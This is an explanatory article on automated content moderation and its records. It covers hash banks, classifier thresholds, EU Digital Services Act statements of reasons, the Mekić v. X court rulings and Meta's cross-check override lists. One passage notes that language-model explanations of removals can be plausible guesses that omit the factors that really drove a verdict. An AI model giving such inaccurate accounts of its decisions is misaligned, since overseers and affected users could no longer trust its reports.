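# Audit trails for automated content removal, the people who can override it, and what they teach about records of AI agents

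## How does an automated removal happen, and what records does it leave?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, listings and accounts may stay on an online platform. On the large platforms, software does most of this work. In an automated removal, software takes down a post or account without a person deciding that case first. Anyone who later wants to check whether the removal was right depends on an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who or what did something, when and on what grounds. Platforms have years of experience with such records. Similar records are now needed for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or calling other software.

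Automated removal is older than the current generation of AI. The American digital-rights group EFF (2026) traces its history from spam filters and keyword blacklists to tools that recognise known images of child abuse and known terrorist material. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist content as "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content the company removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. When the pandemic cut the number of human moderators in 2020, platforms relied more on software. EFF asked them to treat this as a temporary measure, but it became the norm.

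### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a photograph with a line of text across it. The platform's software can first compare it with items the platform has already banned. Comparing whole files is slow, so the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and looks for it in a bank, a stored list of fingerprints of banned items. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains that the choice of hash matters. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, so only exact copies match. A perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA gives similar pictures similar fingerprints, so it can catch altered copies. It is also easier to fool, because somebody can craft a harmless picture whose fingerprint matches that of a banned one, and whoever posts it may be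 penalised.

Some banks serve many platforms. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children keeps one, and so does the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. If someone adds an item to a shared bank by mistake, it can disappear from many places. Matching also doesn't depend on why someone posted an item. An armed group may post footage as propaganda and a human rights group may post the same footage to document a war crime, and the fingerprints will be identical. This hardly matters for known images of child sexual abuse, since almost no context would make them acceptable, and matching works fast and well for those images.

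If nothing in the bank matches, a classifier may score the post. A classifier is a model trained on examples labelled by people. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the post belongs to a forbidden class such as hate speech. The platform chooses a threshold, the score at which it acts. In an example from TSPA, software removes everything that scores above 0.99 and sends everything between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. A platform may set these thresholds to keep wrongful removals below a chosen rate, or to match the number of posts its reviewers can handle. Having fewer reviewers can therefore change what happens to a post even if the model stays the same.

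Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same split, in which an AI model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team. Two identical posts with identical scores can therefore be treated differently a week apart because someone changed a threshold. An entry that records only the outcome will not show whether the model or the threshold caused the difference.

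Posts in the uncertain band go to human reviewers. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), each reviewer at the company works through an assigned queue, and possible bullying goes to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass it up to policy specialists. In these cases, much depends on how the two people know each other. But even before the latest wave of AI, Meta removed millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically and often before anyone had seen the post, according to its *How technology detects violations* (2023).

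The user then receives a notice and can usually appeal, though a person does not necessarily read the appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people make the final decision on appeals against the disabling of an account, but for a single post it says only that the user can appeal. TSPA notes that platforms usually rely less on automation for appeals and quality checks, because automating these safeguards makes a serious fault more likely to go unnoticed.

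### Errors and scale

A false positive is the removal of content that breaks no rule. A false negative is content that breaks a rule but stays up, because nothing detected it or because a reviewer or model allowed it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Meta's 2022 explanation gives a difficult case involving three images: a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline accurate. Software that matches images loosely enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the accurate version.

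Software also repeats its mistakes. In March 2021, a bug at Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for posting the word "Memphis". TSPA uses the case to show how much further an automated error can spread than a moderator's.

The Oversight Board's 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* reports that Meta told the Board it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. Meta set up the Board to rule on disputed moderation decisions and recommend policy changes. The Board calculated that even 99% accuracy, a rate it assumed for illustration, would mean a million mistakes a day.

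Meta has since published lower figures, though they measure something narrower. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removals that were correct, which the company estimates by having people re-label a sample of removed items. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve hit content that broke no rule. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Because people posted hundreds of billions of items in those three months, that could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

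An overall precision figure can also hide a bad category. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company avoids this when it estimates the number of wrongful removals. It measures precision separately for each kind of violation and adds up the results:

wrongful removals = N₁(1 − p₁) + N₂(1 − p₂) + …

N is the number of removals for one kind of violation, and p is the precision for that kind. Meta removes hundreds of millions of items a quarter as spam and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. As a hypothetical example, if 92% of 300 million spam removals were right but only 60% of 8 million incitement removals were, overall precision would still be 91%.

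The published percentages combine removals by software with removals by people, so they do not measure the error rate of automated removal alone. They also exclude false negatives and can hide a brief rise in errors. For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled false positives for what the company called a very brief period.

### The move to AI review in 2025 and 2026

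Most of TikTok's video removals are now automated. IT-Online, citing TikTok's own enforcement report, said the platform removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million (87%) of them through automated detection. For the first quarter of 2026, it reported 184.0 million removals, 178.0 million (97%) of them automated. In the European Union, TikTok handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to company figures reported by Global Dating Insights. The EU count also includes comments, advertisements and shop listings.

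Meta's content moderation was already heavily automated, and the company is now automating more of the work that people still did. In December 2025 it announced that it would move review to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, over the next few years. In March 2026 Meta (2026) added that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers, and that it would switch each area over only once the new systems consistently did better than existing methods. It reported that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, says that AI did about half of Meta's content review by June and was due to do more before the end of the year.

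*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews that Meta employees gave to the Guardian in November. They said that teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, that AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that wrongful removals had become harder to reverse. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. These accounts can both be true. Instagram's rising precision supports Meta's claim about the average, but an average over all languages can improve while some languages get worse, and it doesn't measure how long a user with a good case waits for someone to review it. Settling the dispute would require records of individual removals.

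### Four records of one removal

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires some of those records. Platforms must explain and report their moderation decisions and allow challenges to them. The DSA adds public documents to any records a platform keeps for itself, so a single removal can leave records in four places.

| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal log of the systems' actions | The platform's software and staff | The platform's staff; outsiders only with permission or a legal right |
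| Notice to the user | The platform | The user |
| Entry in a public database | The platform | Anyone, including researchers and regulators |
| Total in a periodic report | The platform | Regulators, researchers, journalists, the public |

The internal log is the most direct record of a removal and the hardest for outsiders to see. The DSA gives them some access. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and a procedure for national regulators to approve researchers' access to internal data.

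The DSA requires that users receive a statement of reasons, which explains each restriction and names the legal provision or platform rule behind it. Online platforms also send a version without personal data to the Transparency Database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. Anyone can search and download the database. In early September 2026, the Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. That is far below TikTok's share, perhaps partly because the database covers much more than social media. Two of the three most common grounds for restrictions concern prohibited products and consumer information, which suggests that many statements come from online shops.

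The periodic transparency report gives only totals. The DSA requires platforms to publish one at least once a year, or every six months for the largest platforms, and to include the error rate of their automated systems. Formats varied widely until a common template took effect in July 2025, and the first reports using it appeared in February 2026. Meta's precision figures come from a separate report for which the company sets its own rules.

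The platform writes all four records. If its software logs the wrong ground for a removal, that error can carry over into the notice, the database entry and the total, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ground is correct. The user is the only outside reader who knows what the post contained, which makes complaints a more independent check than they might seem.

How far anyone can rely on these records depends on four qualities. The first is completeness, which means that every removal has an entry with the facts a checker needs. Finding a missing entry takes outside evidence, such as a user's removal notice that matches no entry in the database. The second is truth when written, which means that the entry matched what happened. If the photograph came down because it resembled a wrongly banked image, but the log records that a classifier found hate speech, the entry is false from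 the start, however carefully it is stored.

Integrity means that nobody has changed or deleted the entry since it was made. Availability means that the people responsible for checking the record can get it in time and in a form they can use. A record can be unavailable even if it has the other three qualities. When the Oversight Board examined cross-check, Meta's system of extra review for selected users' posts, it asked the company 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully, 11 in part and five not at all, and some answers took months.

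## What does the record of a single removal contain?

A removal can leave four records. The statement of reasons is the only one that both the user and the public can read. Article 17 of the DSA governs the version sent to the user, and Article 24(5) governs the public copy. Article 17 applies to every hosting service, including cloud storage and web hosting, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 24(5) applies only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their users' material to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores.

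Under Article 17, a service owes the user a clear and specific statement whenever it removes or hides content, makes it less visible, stops payments, or suspends the service or the account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The statement must contain at least:

- the restriction and, where appropriate, the countries it covers and how long it lasts
- the facts the service relied on, including whether someone reported the content or the service found it on its own initiative
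- whether software detected the content or took part in the decision
- for illegal content, the law in question and why the content breaks it
- for a breach of the terms, the term in question and why the content breaks it
- how to challenge the decision, through the service's own complaints system, an out-of-court dispute body or a court

The article also requires the information to be as precise and specific as the circumstances reasonably allow, and good enough for the user to use those remedies effectively. The list does not require a service to disclose how confident its software was.

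Article 24(5) requires platforms to send the public copy to the Transparency Database without undue delay. The Commission leaves out the ways to challenge a decision because it considers them relevant only to the affected user.

### One removal, field by field

Platforms fill in the same fields whether they submit entries through a web form or in bulk from their own software. The European Commission's *API and Schema* defines each field, and its current version has applied since July 2025.

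As an invented example, suppose that late on 2 March 2026 a user posts a photograph of a bombed market. A line of text across it names the armed group responsible and condemns the attack. A few hours later a classifier gives the post a score of 0.993 for supporting a terrorist organisation. The platform removes everything above 0.99, so the post comes down before anyone at the company has seen it. The user complains, and on 9 March a reviewer restores the post. The platform could have filed this entry on the day of the removal:

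| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on visibility | Removal of content | At least one of the four kinds of restriction |
| Restriction on payments, service or account | Blank | As above |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Yes |
| Term relied on | "Community rules, section 4" | Yes, for this ground |
| Why the content breaks it | "We do not allow support for violent organisations." | Yes, for this ground |
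| Also illegal? | Blank | No |
| Facts relied on | "Our systems found that this content broke our rules." | Yes |
| Category | Risk for public security | Yes |
| Keyword | Terrorist content | No |
| Content type | Image, text | Yes |
| Language | English | No |
| Countries | All 27 EU members | Yes |
| Date of the post | 2 March 2026 | Yes |
| Start of the restriction | 3 March 2026 | Yes |
| End of the restriction | Blank, meaning indefinite | No |
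| Source | The platform's own initiative | Yes |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | Yes |
| Platform's identifier | "RM-20260303-0417" | Yes |

The visibility field shows whether the platform removed a post, disabled access to it, demoted it, restricted it by age, restricted interaction with it or labelled it. The source field shows whether the platform acted on its own initiative or in response to a formal notice under the DSA, a notice from a trusted flagger (an organisation whose reports platforms must handle first) or any other tip.

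The automation fields are coarse. "Fully automated" covers removals based on a match with a banked image, a classifier's score or a language model's output. "Partially automated" would apply whether a reviewer studies a post for ten minutes or just clicks to accept whatever the software suggests.

When an entry arrives, the database adds its own identifier, the platform's name and the time of receipt. Outsiders can use the time of receipt to measure delays. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. For posts made after the database opened that September, entries arrived an average of 9.6 days after the decision.

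### What an investigator would still lack

The biggest gap is that the database does not hold the post itself. Someone reading the example entry could not tell that the text condemned the attack, and so could not tell that the removal was a mistake. The form has an optional field for identifying the content, but it accepts only a product barcode. A barcode can identify a product listing but not a photograph. Product listings make up most of the database, according to Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*. The platform's own identifier could lead back to the post, but only with the platform's help. The Commission refers researchers who need the content to the separate access procedure in Article 40 of the DSA.

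The schema also has no field for the classifier's score, the threshold, the model or its version, the reviewer, a complaint or a reversal. The closest thing to a reversal is the end date, which looks the same whether a one-week restriction expired or a reviewer overturned it as a mistake. The Commission's documentation describes how to create an entry and look up an identifier, but not how to amend an entry. Unless the platform has some other way to correct it, the example entry would still show an indefinite removal after 9 March.

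Kaushal and colleagues compared an earlier version of the schema with Article 17 and found that the schema covered every required item except the ways to challenge a decision. Most of the gaps therefore come from the law rather than the Commission's form. A platform can comply fully with both articles and still publish too little for anyone to reconstruct a decision.

Reconstructing the example would take an internal log with much more detail:

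| Question | Public entry | What the internal log would need |
|---|---|---|
| What did the software examine? | Image and text, in English | A stored copy of the post, with a hash to show that it is the same one |
| Which system acted? | "Fully automated" | The classifier's name and version, or the banked item that matched and who added it |
| How close was the decision? | Nothing | The score of 0.993 and the threshold of 0.99 |
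| Which rule applied? | The name of the term | The wording in force on 3 March |
| Did the account's history count? | Nothing | Any labels or scores on the account that the system used |
| Did the decision stand? | A blank end date | The complaint, the reviewer, the reviewer's grounds and the restoration on 9 March |
| What did the user learn, and when? | Nothing about delivery | The text of the notice and the time it went out |

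An investigator who had the post and the exact version of the classifier could run it again and see whether it still produced a score of 0.993. If the version were unknown, a different score would prove little, because the platform might have retrained the model since. The investigator would also want to know who last changed the threshold, when and why, because the threshold can affect the outcome too.

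Such a log stores removed posts and personal data, and some of those posts, such as images of child abuse, are dangerous or illegal to keep. A platform can reduce the risk by keeping only hashes of the posts in the log and holding the posts themselves in a separate store with tighter access.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

An entry can have every field filled in and still give the wrong reason for the removal. How likely that is depends on who or what wrote the explanation.

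The record often contains a template, a fixed sentence that software selects according to the category of the violation. In the November 2023 data, Kaushal and colleagues found one standard text in the facts field of 99.5% of Google Shopping's statements. TikTok used the sentence "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" in 98.5% of its statements. Facebook and Instagram had only two entries for the field, one for accounts and one for content, which read "This content was determined to violate terms of use." AliExpress was the exception. It gave specific explanations, such as that a seller had chosen the wrong brand name for a product.

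These stock sentences are probably true because they fit almost any removal, which also makes them useless for checking a particular one. If the category behind a sentence is wrong, the sentence is wrong too, and the error is hard to see because the sentence reads just as smoothly. The July 2025 revision changed the lists of categories and keywords, but the facts field is still free text of up to 5,000 characters, and a stock sentence can still fill it.

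A reviewer's note can be more informative, because the person who made the decision can point to the words or the part of the picture that mattered. But people do not always know or admit what swayed them. And if software removed the post and a reviewer looked at it only after a complaint, the note gives the reviewer's reasons and is weak evidence of why the software acted.

Explanations written by a language model are harder to judge, and they will matter more as companies such as Meta hand review over to these models. In some systems, a classifier makes the decision and a language model then writes the reason from the post and the category. The language model has no access to what produced the classifier's score, so it can only offer a plausible guess. In other systems, the same model gives both the verdict and the reason. The reason may then reflect what drove the verdict, but it can also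 omit something that influenced it, such as the user's dialect or a label on the account. In either case, fluency and detail are not evidence that the explanation is correct.

A platform can test an explanation by changing the post and running the model again. Suppose the explanation in the example is that the text praises the armed group. The tester first removes the text. If the score drops only from 0.993 to 0.991, the photograph was enough to bring the post down and the explanation is misleading. If the score falls to 0.2, the text did matter, but the classifier might have reacted to the group's name and not to any praise. To check this, the tester can keep the condemnation and replace the name with that of an invented group. The platform would need to repeat such tests over many posts and languages to learn much about the model in general.

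Nobody can run this test from the Transparency Database, because it contains neither the post nor the model. Kaushal and colleagues could therefore count how often a sentence recurred but couldn't check how often it was true. The schema also has no field for who or what wrote an explanation, so researchers can't reliably identify the model-written ones.

### Danny Mekić's case against X

A user who wants more information than the statement of reasons contains can seek it under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, did this after X, formerly Twitter, hid his account.

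On 11 October 2023 Mekić posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post as a possible breach of the company's child abuse policy, and X restricted his account. His name no longer came up as a suggestion, his posts vanished from search results, and users who didn't follow him stopped seeing them in their timelines. X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he found out from other users. On 16 October X reviewed the case, decided the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him.

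The Amsterdam District Court gave two judgments on consecutive days in July 2024. In the second, on 5 July, it tested three messages from X against Article 17 of the DSA (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). An automatic reply of 15 October contained none of the required information. X could not show that an email of 14 November had arrived, and the judge found it far too general anyway. A letter of 12 January 2024 identified the post but gave neither the extent of the restriction nor any way to challenge it. X argued that the number of posts on its platform made individual statements of reasons disproportionate. The judge rejected this argument because the DSA puts extra duties on large platforms.

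Commentators have slightly overstated the outcome. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court declared a breach of Article 17. The judge did find a breach, but refused to declare it formally or to order a new statement, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him. On this reasoning, a platform that explains itself only after the user sues may escape an order to do so. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) calls the $1.87 that Mekić won the first damages award under the DSA, but the judge awarded it for breach of contract. X also had to give him a proper point of contact.

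In the unproven email, X described automated mechanisms that analyse posts and may restrict their reach, with safeguards for journalists and researchers. X argued in court that Mekić was a journalist, but in the messages quoted in the judgments it did not explain why the safeguards failed. The email is also hard to reconcile with the public record, because Kaushal and colleagues found that X reported no automated detection in the statements it filed between 19 and 28 November 2023. X may have mislabelled its statements, or filed none for restrictions like this one.

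The data protection judgment, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), came from the same court a day earlier, on 4 July. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. It also gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. X had answered Mekić's request by pointing to its privacy policy. The court held that the policy described how X might process data in general, but not what X had done with his.

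According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, the court ordered X to disclose the factors behind the automated decision, along with reputation scores, labels and data from an internal system called Guano, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. Outsiders almost never see logs like Guano. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion written in support of Mekić's position, describes it as a chronological record of the actions taken on an account, with dates and notes. Guano links the work of the moderation systems, spam filters and advertising settings.

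Irion and colleagues rely on two rulings of the EU's highest court. In *Pankki* (2023), the court held that log files can fall under the right of access. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), it held that people have a right to an explanation, in terms a layperson can follow, of how an automated system reached a specific decision about them. A general description of the algorithm is not enough, but the company doesn't have to disclose the mathematical formula. A template such as Facebook's would almost certainly fail this standard.

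The standard does not cover every removal. The Amsterdam judges cited official guidance under which an effect is significant if it could, for example, considerably change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or last a long time. Hiding an account can qualify. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a Belgian court in Ghent also ruled against Meta over a hidden account, because Meta had not disclosed the automated decision-making or its logic. Removing a single post may not have a significant enough effect. The right to a copy of one's data has no such threshold, so it is more useful to most users.

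X resisted releasing the log. In August 2024 it offered Mekić some information if he signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. In March 2025 the district court declined to lift or reduce the penalties, finding that X could have complied and had chosen not to. X released Guano notes but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. Before the appeal ruling, Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data or face daily* (2026).

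On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected most of the redactions. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the judges had read the uncensored notes and reviewed X's objections section by section. X could not show how letting Mekić see the labels on his own account would help anyone evade its systems. The labels used for advertising, for instance, only reflected a level of reliability and did not reveal the underlying logic. Irion and colleagues had similarly argued that Guano records the results of moderation, not how it works. That makes the log safer to disclose, but even an uncensored copy might not show why the software flagged the post.

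The court let X withhold employees' names. It also let X give only the day of each automated action, because bot operators could use exact times to learn how fast the systems respond. The concern is reasonable, but withholding the times removes useful evidence. A restriction two seconds after a post went up would almost prove that no person had looked at it, while one six hours later would not show whether anyone had.

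The ruling took effect immediately, but the Dutch government regards compliance as a matter for the two parties. *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* (van Bruggen, 2026), the justice ministry's reply to questions from parliament, adds that the court applied existing law without reinterpreting it. Other users can therefore make the same request, though it took Mekić two and a half years to win access to the log of a five-day restriction.

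## Who can override an automated removal?

An override is a decision by an authorised person, or a standing exception set by one, that blocks or reverses an automated action. The safeguards for journalists that X mentioned to Danny Mekić are an example. The best evidence on how overrides work comes from Meta's cross-check system, which gives some posts extra review before the company removes them. A whistleblower leaked documents about the system in 2021, and the Oversight Board then spent more than a year examining it.

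### How cross-check became public

Cross-check dates from 2013, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Teams across the company listed accounts they thought would be risky to penalise by mistake, such as those of politicians, journalists, human rights groups and important business partners. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the lists. After that, any employee could propose one, but only a designated group could add it. In October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users and "entities", which include pages and groups.

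The Oversight Board first heard of cross-check in 2021, while it was reviewing the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Meta had left the program out of its submission and described it only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had received different treatment. The company said then that cross-check applied to "a small number of decisions". In September the Wall Street Journal, citing documents from former employee Frances Haugen, reported that the program covered almost six million accounts. Meta admitted that its description had been misleading, according to ITPro's *Facebook's Oversight Board demands more transparency*. The newspaper's count and Meta's may use different dates or definitions.

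Meta then asked the Board for advice. The Board's December 2022 opinion describes three mechanisms that applied whenever software or a reviewer flagged a post for removal or another penalty.

### Technical corrections

Meta's systems first checked for a technical correction, a standing exception that blocks almost any attempt, by software or by a reviewer, to enforce a particular rule against a particular account. For example, some reputable publishers post so often that Meta's spam classifier misclassifies them as spammers, and a correction prevents the classifier from acting on that error.

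Meta told the Board that it applied about a thousand technical corrections a day, roughly one for every 100,000 enforcement attempts. In September 2022 it said that four corrections were active. They mainly concerned impersonation and spam or other inauthentic behaviour. It did not say how many accounts benefited or what kind they were.

Narrow exceptions can add up to a broad one. Meta acknowledged that different teams had applied different corrections to the same account, which together shielded it from many kinds of enforcement. Nobody had decided to exempt the account from the rules in general. An auditor who checked each correction separately might have found them all reasonable and missed their combined effect.

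The Board wanted Meta to bar corrections for serious violations, have two separate teams approve each correction, and audit the actions that corrections blocked. It pointed out that a thousand a day was few enough to check. Meta replied that several teams, including legal and policy staff, already reviewed new corrections. It promised to publish the number of accounts with corrections every year and to keep working to prevent exemptions for very severe violations. It would not commit to having two separate teams do the audits, because it wanted its operations staff free for urgent cases.

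### Extra review for listed accounts

If no correction applied, the system checked whether the account was on a cross-check list. Meta called this route Early Response Secondary Review and renamed it Sensitive Entity Secondary Review in April 2024.

Suppose that a cabinet minister had posted the photograph of the bombed market from the earlier example on Facebook in 2022. The ordinary user's post came down within hours because of a classifier's score. The minister's post would have stayed up, where anyone could see and share it, through as many as five reviews:

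1. Software or a reviewer flags the post.
2. A regional team that knows the language and the country examines it.
3. The Early Response Team, which has more expertise in Meta's rules, examines it and can order its removal.
4. For a difficult case, that team brings in policy specialists, lawyers, and local public policy and communications staff.
5. In rare cases, the decision goes to Meta's global leadership.

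A post stayed up if any reviewer after the first step found that it broke no rule, so the process favoured leaving posts up. Suppose that each extra reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. After two extra reviews, a wrongly flagged post has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of coming down. But a post that does break the rules has a 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% chance of staying up, and after four extra reviews this rises to 34%. Real reviewers are not independent. The Early Response Team, for instance, relied on the regional team's translations and notes, so it could repeat that team's errors.

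The Early Response Team could also apply exceptions that ordinary reviewers could not. One allows a violating post to stay up if it is in the public interest, and another covers posts that break the letter of a rule but not its intent. Only about one in 10,000 flagged items reached reviewers with these powers through cross-check. Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading because few users' posts reached a reviewer who could apply all of those policies.

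If a government asked Meta to remove a post, a specialised team could do so immediately, even if the account was on a cross-check list.

For everything else, the regional team aimed to finish in 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was, but the mean time to a final decision was more than five days. The mean was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one item spent 222 days in the queue. Meta told the Board that most people see a post soon after it goes up, so a removal after five days comes too late to prevent much of the harm.

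The Board's example is a video posted by the footballer Neymar. Press reports described it as intimate imagery of another person, shared without consent. The Guardian reported that, according to an internal review, the video had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It later told the Board that removing the video had been the only consequence, although it would normally have disabled the account.

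### Extra review for ranked posts

In 2021 Meta added a review process that could cover any user's posts. An algorithm called the cross-check ranker scores flagged posts on how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be wrong, how many people the post may reach and how sensitive the account is. Posts that score high enough stay up and join a queue for review.

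Ranked posts, unlike those from listed accounts, were not guaranteed a review. The regional teams had to handle listed accounts first and could review ranked posts only in the time left, though Meta sometimes sent ranked posts to outside contractors. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, the system applied the original penalty.

This default probably caused many wrongful removals. Meta tracks an overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses. For ranked posts, it was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. If the unreviewed posts were like the reviewed ones, about 70 to 80% of the default removals were mistakes. The true share may have been lower, because posts with higher scores had priority for review.

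The rate for listed accounts varied much more, between 30% and 90% over about a year. The lists were preventing many mistakes when the rate was 90%, since reviewers judged nine out of ten flags to be wrong, but at 30% most of the posts that the lists kept up did break the rules.

### Did the lists protect the right people?

Meta defends cross-check as a way to prevent wrongful removals. It gave the Board examples of people whose posts its ordinary systems had removed by mistake, such as journalists reporting from conflict zones where banned groups operate, and members of minorities who repost hate speech aimed at them in order to condemn it. Meta also lists dissidents and human rights defenders, whose opponents may organise false reports against them. When Meta wrongly removes something from a page with millions of followers, all of them lose access to it.

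The Board agreed that Meta needed some way to catch such mistakes, but found that the lists served business interests more directly. A dedicated team made sure every eligible government official and organisation was on them. Businesses could qualify by spending enough or bringing in enough revenue. Meta had no comparable system for journalists and human rights defenders, whose inclusion depended on whether individual employees thought of them. The company also ranked accounts partly by how far up its hierarchy a mistake would cause trouble. Its "extremely high severity" tag meant a complaint might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer.

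The programme's coverage of different regions also tracked revenue. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the accounts and pages on the lists and 42% of the content that went through this kind of review.

The Board could not determine exactly who benefited. It repeatedly asked for the list, and after almost five months Meta supplied a version without names, citing its legal duty to protect users' privacy. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts, even the country, language and category were missing. Meta didn't tell users they were on a list, or tell people who reported a listed account that special procedures applied.

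Meta also couldn't show that its extra reviewers made better decisions. It judged cross-check by how often reviewers overturned the original flag, and wanted that rate to be high. But if reviewers clear 80% of the posts they see, the flags may be unreliable, or the reviewers may be too lenient with important people. To find out, Meta could have other reviewers judge a sample of the same posts without knowing who wrote them. It already does something similar for its published precision figures. Yet the Board saw no evidence that Meta was comparing the accuracy of cross-check with that of its normal quality controls, and Meta had no statistically significant data on whether listed accounts received lighter penalties.

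The overturn rates for ranked posts are good evidence that doubtful removals deserve a second look. The evidence for guaranteeing protection to named accounts is much weaker, especially when protecting those accounts took reviewers away from ranked posts that more consistently followed the rules.

### What Meta has changed

Meta had begun to tighten the system before the Board reported. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), it announced formal criteria for adding accounts, fewer employees with the power to add them and a yearly review of the lists. But the Board found in 2022 that a single employee could still add an account to a list without a required review.

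Of the Board's 32 recommendations, Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, refused five and said it would assess one. It refused to let users apply for a place on the lists, to ask listed users to recommit to the rules, to mark listed accounts publicly, or to warn people who reported them that special procedures applied. It argued mainly that these steps would attract attackers and people trying to game the system. It also refused to publish how many views violating posts received while they waited for review. Security concerns can't explain that refusal, because a view total identifies nobody. Meta said it already published figures on how common harmful content was and would not break them down further.

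Meta sometimes changed little when it accepted a recommendation in part. The Board asked that at least two employees from different teams approve each addition to a list. Meta marked this as "Implementing in Part", but it declined to add more operations staff to the process and offered yearly audits and quality checks instead. These checks can lead Meta to remove an account that should never have been on the list, but only after the account has been protected for months.

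Meta went further in other areas. It said it already removed some extremely severe content while that content awaited the extra review, and it promised to clear the backlog and set deadlines for decisions. Users can now ask Meta not to list them, though the company won't confirm whether they were ever on a list.

The programme has been growing since 2025. In March of that year, the cross-check teams asked the Board how they could cover more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025). One result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, a separate system that sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority. A majority vote favours keeping posts up less than the review of listed accounts does, because in that review a single reviewer can keep a post up.

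In its latest detailed account, from March 2026, Meta said that software now re-examines many listed accounts before their protection expires and sends frequent offenders to staff for possible removal from the list. Regional teams can nominate accounts before elections and other sensitive local events. Public policy teams usually help fill the list of politicians and government bodies, and specialists outside those teams have begun to check it.

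Several of the Board's main requests were still open more than three years after its opinion. Meta had not separated accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons, and was still refining the criteria it had promised to publish. It had built the systems to calculate false-positive figures for cross-check, but was still validating the data and deciding how to share them.

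Meta has also described an override that software triggers automatically. If an item in one of its banks of prohibited images and videos suddenly matches a large number of posts, the system pauses enforcement based on that item so that someone can check whether it belongs there. If nobody checks in time, the pause becomes permanent. A shortage of reviewers therefore leaves these posts up, whereas under the 2022 rules it led to the removal of ranked posts.

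### Correction after removal

Meta uses cross-check before removing content and High Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) afterwards to find mistakes. HIPO ranks content that Meta has acted against and queues likely errors for another human review.

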